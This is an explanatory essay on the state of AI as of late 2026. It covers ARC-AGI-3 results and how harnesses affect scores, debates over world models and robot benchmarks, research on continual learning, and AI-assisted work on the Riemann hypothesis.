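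An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that squaring the ratio of human to AI actions reduces the reward for blind trial and error, and that the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The claim that humans score 100 per cent therefore means that people can finish every game. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

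No leading model scored above about half a per cent on the test in March 2026. ARC Prize (2026) described this as the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. Alberto records scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, then 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. He guessed that AI would saturate the test by the end of the year.

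GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September under the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played. It wrote itself notes in a compact code it had invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In another experiment, where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

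In the more favourable of the foundation's two set-ups, Astra beat the median human on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. But once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

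### One model, two scores

Astra scored 99.9 per cent in the favourable set-up, which was OpenAI's own harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary. The foundation ran both harnesses at every reasoning setting, and results for four of them are below.

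| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with reasoning turned off in OpenAI's harness than at full effort in the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the summary of earlier play probably accounts for much of the gain.

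OpenAI had made the case for its harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the original harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the foundation's later tests of Astra suggest the same conclusion.

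If a person forgot their train of thought after each move and had only a notepad to go by, a poor result would show that they take bad notes, but it would be weak evidence about whether they can learn a game. Astra's 99.9 per cent is therefore better evidence of what ARC-AGI-3 set out to measure, and its 62.7 per cent is better evidence of how well the model manages its own memory. The foundation defends the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should cope under it, and because it gives every company's model the same conditions. Comparisons between models do need equal conditions, and TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness.

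Software alone cannot explain Astra's result, since Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with much the same help. OpenAI's harness also contained no advice about the games. Scores from harnesses that do contain such advice can be very misleading. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built the harness by hand, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

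Scores still differed between harnesses in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its maker's harness and 70.3 per cent without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. The paper that won the best-paper prize describes a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. A model's experience of a game does not change its parameters in any of these set-ups, so ARC-AGI-3 leaves open whether AI can learn things after deployment and retain them.

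### How Chollet's view moved

In 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the rush into language models had drawn research away from other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark a month after Astra's launch, but the ARC Prize Foundation's position had changed considerably by then.

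By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs", while maintaining that AGI still needed new ideas. This ranking affects any count of breakthroughs, because Khoja and Hiscott treated the first reasoning model as a standard breakthrough, whereas an advance comparable to the language model would be a paradigm shift. People who agree on what happened in 2024 can therefore still disagree about how much is missing.

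The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in spring 2026 that reasoning models do well only on subjects their training covered and where answers can be checked exactly. It said human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast is too strong, since a doctor reasons much better about illness than about engines, but people can solve simple unfamiliar problems without special training. Astra then managed unfamiliar games too. After its launch, the foundation called the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization" in a post that Chollet reviewed. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

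### Text and the physical world

LeCun argues that language models cannot learn a world model by predicting text. A world model is an internal representation of how the physical world behaves, which lets a system predict what happens next.

Part of LeCun's argument compares how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million), roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need more than 100,000 years to read that text.

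LeCun also objects to the method. A model can give every possible next word a probability because the list of words is finite. But a video has practically unlimited possible next frames, and most of their detail, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, is unpredictable. He concludes that a system should predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore the rest.

Bytes are a poor measure of information, because each video frame is nearly the same as the one before. People blind from birth also understand solid objects, though they learn through touch and movement, which a text-only model lacks too. A more practical difficulty for LeCun is that the leading models no longer learn from text alone. They also train on images and on long practice with feedback, so the strict form of his argument does not apply to them.

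LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built a video model on his principle. It turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the frames that follow. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) borrows a method from psychologists who study infants. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos that differed only in that one broke a physical rule. As a measure of surprise, they used the distance between the model's prediction and what came next. This distance was usually greater for the impossible video. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that reasoned about the videos in words, did little better than guessing.

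### Judging impossible videos

Meta's researchers then made the test harder. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses computer-generated scenes to test four principles:

- permanence: hidden objects still exist;
- immutability: objects keep their properties, such as shape;
- continuity: objects move along unbroken paths;
- solidity: objects do not pass through one another.

*LikePhys* (2025) explains that the two videos in a pair differ by a single violation of physical law. The new scenes also have moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. People almost always identified the possible videos, but most of the models scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

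These results are bad for language models, but no better for LeCun's alternative. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes training a video model of his type on recordings from cameras worn by small children, on the theory that a child's view might teach physics better than internet clips. The training did not significantly improve the model's performance on IntPhys 2. LeCun could answer that children also need to push, drop and chew things, but that answer would weaken his argument from the optic nerve.

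IntPhys 2's published scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show how a system like GPT-6 Astra would do. A high score would also need checking. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many physics tests from superficial cues, such as the way objects typically move in a dataset. The MVP benchmark guards against this by pairing nearly identical videos that have the same question but opposite answers, and requiring the model to get both right. A model that guesses at random between two answers gets both right only a quarter of the time.

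### Robots

Robots provide a less artificial test, since a robot with a poor model of the world fails at physical tasks. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a successor to its earlier video model. After training on about 62 hours of robot footage, it could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company focused on world models, so he now has a commercial as well as a scientific stake in the argument.

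In November 2026 the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote programs to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each had five practice runs per task before being tested in a changed room. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, launched less than three months earlier, scored 46.1.

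All nine models got perfect scores for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, they always pressed it between the palms because they could not get the fingers to grip.

That pattern fits LeCun's complaint better than the results of any video quiz. The models could plan a route, which language describes well, but failed at contact and grip, which language hardly describes. The controls may explain some of the failure. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, engineers gave an Astra model better control software, and its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model. A skilled human programmer working with the same simulated hands would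 make a useful comparison.

### Rewording a problem

If a system has learned a method, changing the names and numbers in a problem should not affect its accuracy. Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh tested this with school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested about 25 models. Scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed, although the strongest models' scores fell very little.

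Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy more. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy on questions like this fell by as much as 65 per cent, and even OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1-preview, lost more than a sixth of its score. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

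Early reasoning models reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard competition problems so that the usual solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems, and a Google reasoning model scored about 13 points lower. Many errors came from applying a familiar method where it no longer worked.

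In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and added discs until the models' accuracy collapsed. The models had to write out every move, and a ten-disc tower needs 1,023 moves while a 15-disc tower needs 32,767. Critics replied that the models ran out of room to write their answers, and that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. The experiment's own rules had partly created the limit it exposed.

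All three studies used models that are now old. The nearest equivalent from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, because each game has new rules, not just new wording. Judging by the private games, Astra can apply a general way of learning to unfamiliar settings, at least when the setting is small and its rules never change. This takes broader transfer than solving a familiar problem with the names and numbers changed, but narrower transfer than people show when they start a new job.

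### What a pass or a fail proves

A failed test shows a gap in one system, with one set-up, on one date. Lost memory partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent, and a limit on output length partly explains the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A tester needs to remove such obstacles and try again before treating a failure as a missing ability. If the failure persists through better harnesses and several generations of models, as it did for models without reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, it is evidence of a limit in the method.

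If a system passes such a test, that is evidence that the ability was not missing, or not in the form claimed, unless a system could pass without it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. Nobody would call either system generally intelligent, so a score of 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general intelligence. A near-perfect score on private games that differ from one another is much stronger evidence.

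Astra's success therefore weakens the part of the sceptics' argument that relies on the gap ARC-AGI-3 measured, but not the parts that rely on other gaps, such as grip.

### Replacing a beaten test

When AI passes a test that was supposed to be out of reach, someone proposes a harder one, and enthusiasts complain, sometimes rightly, that sceptics are moving the goalposts. A replacement is fair if the designers said beforehand what a pass would and would not prove, they admit what the pass did prove, the new test measures the same thing, and capable people can still pass it.

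The foundation does well on the first two. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Chollet also said, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and when scores did rise rapidly, the foundation agreed that this was real progress. LeCun's claim is harder to test. If a language model learns to do the laundry, he could credit the images and robot practice in its training instead of the text. He would have to say which ingredients count as the approach he rejects.

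The series still has a built-in bias. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for tasks that current systems fail. If they tried a hundred kinds of task and published only the one on which AI did worst, the launch score would be close to zero even if AI matched people on the other 99. A low score on a new version therefore doesn't measure how far away AGI is.

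How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months against a model running in its developer's own harness, though no model has yet saturated it under the standard harness. Part of the acceleration comes from attention, since all the leading laboratories now report ARC scores and the 2026 contests offered two million dollars in prizes. But attention alone would not make the versions so short-lived if tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI were still plentiful.

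The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. Untrained members of the public could solve the earlier versions, and the new one will be a fair successor if they can solve it too. If only unusually inventive people can, the foundation will have moved the goal beyond matching a capable human, and a model that fails might be no worse at inventing than most people.

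## Continual learning, the gap most often named

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but playing it does not change the model's parameters. Optimists and sceptics agree that AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills after release without losing old ones, but they disagree about how big a problem this is. Hassabis and Karpathy both list it as missing, and its absence accounts for the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored for long-term memory storage. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

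### What a released model cannot do

An office assistant who is corrected after misfiling an invoice will usually file the next one correctly, but a language model will do so only if the correction is in its context window. The model's parameters, or weights, don't change during use, and text in the context window disappears when the session ends or newer text pushes it out.

The size of the context window is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day. Over 230 working days that comes to about 7 million words, or roughly 9 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Windows of a million tokens exist, and researchers already test memory methods at ten million. Finding the few sentences in that record that matter today is harder, and turning a year of small corrections into better judgement is harder still.

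Developers also have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, points out in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a system because it behaves today as it did yesterday. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which creates security and consistency problems. Safety tests run before release would no longer apply to the model in use.

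### How new training overwrites old

A company willing to accept those risks would still face catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when training adds new ones. Even a model with only two weights can show this. Suppose it answers a question by computing *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The old question has inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2, and the new question has inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 3.

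| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Old question (should be 2) | New question (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new question alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both in turn | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new question alone raises *w*₁ until the answer is right. It leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *w*₂ has no effect on that answer, and the answer to the old question rises from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both questions right, but the new question alone cannot determine *w*₂. If training alternates between the two questions, the error on the old one halves each round and the weights converge to 3 and −1. Capacity also matters, because two weights can fit two facts of this kind but not, in general, three.

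Training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it also happens in large models, where every fact shares its weights with many others. Transformer explains that the human brain divides the work between the hippocampus, which quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

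Some forgetting is less severe than it looks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a model was trained only on new facts, its recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered as the training continued, before a slower decline began. The training had shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts together, which hid them without erasing them. In a pretrained language model, however, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, which is seldom true of facts about the world.

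### Notes and the context window

The simplest approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on the context window and the agent's notes. If that is enough, continual learning needs no new training method.

The cleanest test varies an agent's past experience and holds the next task fixed. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with mystery stories. An agent could ask up to 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation of an incomplete story. It started either with no earlier stories or after working through six different ones, with their solutions still in its context. If it had learned how to question from the earlier stories, it should have done better after them.

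Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. None of the other four models showed a gain distinguishable from chance, and one did slightly worse. The models did far better when they saw the opening turns of a good dialogue about the story they were being tested on. With these hints, Qwen averaged 50 points above its initial score, but it retained a gain of only 12.6 points without them.

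A second experiment taught agents a computation with a worked example, then tested them on new inputs. Some agents saw the example's answer with an explanation and code, while others saw only the answer.

| Model | Explanation and code | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94% | 6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 32% |

A person who saw only the answer would struggle too, and adapting someone else's code is a modest kind of learning. Still, the result shows that frozen models can pick up new methods from a good written procedure in the context window, but are much worse at working out the procedure for themselves.

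*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), from a team including University College London researchers, comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five successive assignments in one job. In one engineering task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, gets it through a security review and writes the notice to customers. Later assignments reuse what the agent found earlier, and it must pass each one to reach the next. Its notes carry over from task to task, but its weights stay fixed.

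The best of 17 set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, cleared 47.7 per cent of the levels when it could revise once after feedback, and finished all five levels in 28 tasks. This figure understates its performance because levels it never reached count as failures. It passed 286 of the 378 levels it attempted, about three quarters. The marking is also imperfect. The automated marker agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of individual criteria, but a level has 27 criteria on average, and failing any one of them fails the level. If the disagreements fell at random, more than half of the levels would contain at least one.

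Six models averaged 28.2 per cent in one harness and 16.8 per cent in another, so some of the shortfall is an ordinary engineering problem. But the exam does not yet measure how much any agent learned. The team acknowledges that this would require a matched run in which the harness wipes the agent's memory before every task. Without that run, a high score may only mean that the agent was good at the work from the start.

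### Retrieval from a store

When the notes on past work no longer fit in the context window, the harness keeps them outside the model, looks up the ones that seem relevant to a new task, and copies those into the context.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test of this approach on 97 tasks with a frozen model, Mistral Large. Without memory, the model succeeded on 6.4 per cent of single attempts. A memory store built from its own experience raised this to 10.3 per cent, and one built from instruction raised it to 17.0 per cent. But with instruction the model went on solving only 65 per cent of the tasks it had already solved, against 88 per cent with experience. Neither kind of memory raised the share of tasks that the model solved on all four attempts, which was 3.1 per cent in every condition.

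The success rate reached 28.9 per cent when Mistral Large read a store that a stronger model, Anthropic's Sonnet, had built. Some of that gain may come from stored solutions to the same tasks, but the result fits what Cheng and colleagues found about worked procedures. The quality of the notes seems to limit these systems more than the ability to read them, and better models should write better notes.

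The essay *Continual Learning* objects that a store of this kind is memory, not learning. A learner also has to refine its skills and apply them to situations that no record describes. A note can record that a customer wants invoices in euros, but an experienced bookkeeper's sense that a column of figures looks wrong is much harder to write down. If most expertise is of the second kind, retrieval will not supply it.

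### Replaying old data

The other approaches change the weights. The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, as in the last row of the two-weight table. Replay used to require keeping the old data, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can generate its own examples for replay.

They taught a small model of two million parameters four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, and trained on both. The forgetting disappeared. The quantity that training minimises becomes

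total penalty = penalty on new data + λ × penalty on replayed data

where λ sets how strongly training protects the old abilities. The best version of the second term measured how far the new model's probabilities had moved from those of the frozen copy. The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing hardware, on about 200,000 examples. Replay of the model's own text almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

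Replay stopped working when the model had no capacity left. Marek and colleagues trained a six-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and found that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without that loss. This matters commercially because developers now train some small, cheap models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

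These experiments used models far smaller than Astra and at most four tasks in a row. People also chose the tasks and supplied clean training data. An agent at work gets half-finished jobs and ambiguous feedback, and would have to decide for itself what to learn from them.

Continual learning methods are already useful in narrow industrial work. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without losing the earlier ones, even though not all the old sensor data could be kept. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. The task stayed the same throughout, which is much easier than learning an employee's changing job.

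### Updating some weights during use

One way to limit forgetting is to update only a small part of the model. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a table of memory rows to a model with half a billion parameters. At each training step, they updated only the rows that the new examples used most. The model gained 2.5 percentage points on a medical exam, while its scores on two tests of older abilities changed by about one point or less. Ordinary training produced a larger gain on the exam but larger losses on the other tests, so small updates may avoid forgetting partly because the model learns less from them.

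*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what an agent does, stores the records for replay and trains on them in the background while the agent keeps working. On one adversarial task, what the agent learned through weight updates carried over better to later situations than what it learned in context, and the updates caused less forgetting. This is direct evidence against relying on the context window alone, but one task is not enough to be conclusive.

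Google Research has the most ambitious design, a method modelled on sleep. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published a post about it on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method.

1. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast short-term components, much as a context window does.
2. While "asleep", it takes no input. It switches on small dormant sub-networks and transfers the new information into them, so that new facts get fresh parameters instead of displacing old ones. It then clears the short-term components for reuse.
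3. Still asleep, it "dreams". It generates artificial examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them and trains on the ones that remain.

The researchers taught the model one unfamiliar language after another. It still translated the earlier languages almost as well as before, whereas ordinary training and learning in context both led to forgetting. The method also did well on recall from texts of up to ten million tokens. It combines most of the earlier remedies, and the model's capacity grows as it learns, which addresses the limit that Marek and colleagues found. The mathematics experiments used an open model of eight billion parameters. Google's results do not show whether the method still works after thousands of sleep cycles or on a model the size of Astra.

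### Sutton's alternative

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks these methods patch a design that was wrong from the start. He sees all learning as continual and a separate training phase as odd. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their case. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

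The solution is supposed to come from the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. The algorithm addresses a different problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on a long series of tasks gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. When the researchers trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another, accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network achieves.

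Continual backpropagation tracks how much each unit contributes to the network's output. At every step it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units, giving them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights so that the reset does not disturb the network's answers. This kept the networks able to learn. But the researchers measured performance on the current pair, and the algorithm does not by itself preserve performance on earlier pairs. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. The experiment therefore supports a claim about staying able to learn, and Sutton's confidence about forgetting goes well beyond that evidence.

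His broader plan does more to address that point. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component would learn continually, and each weight would have its own learned step size. A weight that holds settled knowledge could then change very slowly while a spare one changes fast. This is still a plan, and Oak Lab has yet to show it working at scale.

### Four sizes for one gap

At the other end of the range, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Khoja and Hiscott quote him that month suggesting that developers might train models to learn better within the context, and perhaps update the weights as the model reads. Hassabis wants more. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that a model should itself change over time, not just hold a user's data in its context window, and that the technique for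 this "has not been cracked yet". He mentioned DeepMind's game-playing programs as a precedent but conceded that games are much easier than the real world.

The right-hand column below translates each view into the three sizes of advance. Only Khoja and Hiscott used those terms themselves.

| Who | View of the gap | Size of advance it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (August 2025) | Learning in context may go most of the way, using ideas close to present ones | Business as usual |
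| Khoja and Hiscott (October 2025) | A real memory solution, perhaps lasting weight updates | One standard breakthrough |
| Hassabis (January 2026) | The model itself has to change, and no known method does this well | At least a standard breakthrough |
| Sutton | Deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" | Paradigm shift |

Sutton's words in the last row come from The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. His "quarter of intelligence" can't be converted into a number of breakthroughs or years, because one idea could supply half of the remainder or ten ideas could supply very little. Both men have a commercial interest in this question, since Amodei sells frozen models with good harnesses and Sutton's company exists to replace them.

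The experiments of 2026 best fit the middle rows. Several fairly simple methods let small models learn new material without losing the old, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole approach must be replaced. But frozen agents with notes do not yet score high enough to support Amodei's suggestion.

### What has reached users

By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general model that retains what it learns from use by changing its own weights. Some products have a simpler kind of memory. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex keep notes and reusable procedures under rules that their developers set. Google's Personal Intelligence, released in January, draws on a user's own data, and Hassabis called it the "first baby steps". Search Engine Journal treats the sleep method as a research design that might be released in a product later.

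Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month left in the year, that prediction looks too early, unless good note-taking counts as a satisfying solution. The delay does not show that the problem is deep, because a laboratory could have a working method and hold it back because of the trust and safety problems that Goodhart describes, especially in a year when several laboratories struggled to control models whose weights were fixed.

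### What would show that the gap is small or large

*Continual Learning Exam* lacks what would be the most useful experiment, in which two copies of an agent do the same few hundred jobs with the same feedback, but only one keeps its memory between jobs. The important measurement is the difference between their scores and how it changes as the jobs accumulate, since either score alone means little.

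Continual learning is a small gap if the copy with memory, its weights frozen, pulls ahead, keeps widening its lead, and also leads on kinds of work its notes do not describe. In that case, better models should also close the difference Cheng and colleagues found between learning from a worked procedure and learning from an answer. Their tests used no model newer than this spring's, and the exam's best agent ran on a model from July, so repeating the tests and the exam with Astra would be a cheap first step.

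The gap is medium-sized if notes stop helping after a few dozen jobs, but a model of Astra's size can absorb hundreds of successive weight updates, through replay or added parameters, without its old scores falling. That would take a real engineering advance on methods that already work at small scale.

The gap is large if the lead flattens early however good the notes are and does not widen from one generation of models to the next, and if full-scale weight updates keep making models lose old abilities as they gain new ones, even when the models have spare capacity. In that case the small-scale successes would resemble the 1954 translation demonstration, and Sutton's view that the foundations need reworking would look much stronger.

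## AI at work on open problems in mathematics and AI research

If continual learning needs a method that nobody has found yet, many optimists expect AI systems to help find it. Sceptics reply that present systems cannot make conceptual advances and so cannot invent their successors. Their argument has three steps.

1. A language model learns from existing text and from practice on problems with checkable answers, so it can only recombine what people already know.
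2. The remaining gaps need ideas that the existing literature does not contain.
3. Therefore people will have to find those ideas, at the pace of human discovery.

The argument was hard to test while AI had discovered little. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle several famous problems in mathematics, and the leading laboratories published estimates of how much of their own research AI does.

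### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

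Those zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual smooth estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. A generalised version gives similar limits for primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7.

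### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. Suppose the equation has *N* solutions, and a mathematician constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that has a zero at every one of them, each repeated *m* times. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so *Nm* ≤ *D* and *N* ≤ *D*/*m*. With *D* at 1,000 and *m* at 10, there are at most 100 solutions, and a larger *m* would lower that limit. Producing repeated zeros takes calculus, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers.

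According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute for repeated zeros, a chain of theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Theta lifts carry a highly symmetric function from one setting into another, and each lift takes the place of one more repeated zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 when *X* is a million.

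*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises about six weeks of work, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He tried out two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the primes. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

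Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since his student days, contributed the choice of direction, and the model supplied much of the technical invention. In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell University mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Nobody has run the same model without Alpöge, or with a less expert partner, so we can't tell how much he mattered. According to Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August but had made significant progress on a related problem. A better model, OpenAI's argument or Alpöge's choice of approach could have contributed to the success three months later.

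Alpöge's account is also the main evidence about who did what, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The company had gone public the day before his announcement. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

### What the computers checked

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than a paper. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that this is one computer checking another's work. It responds that several people have written kernels in different programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The kernels also work by exact logic, unlike a language model.

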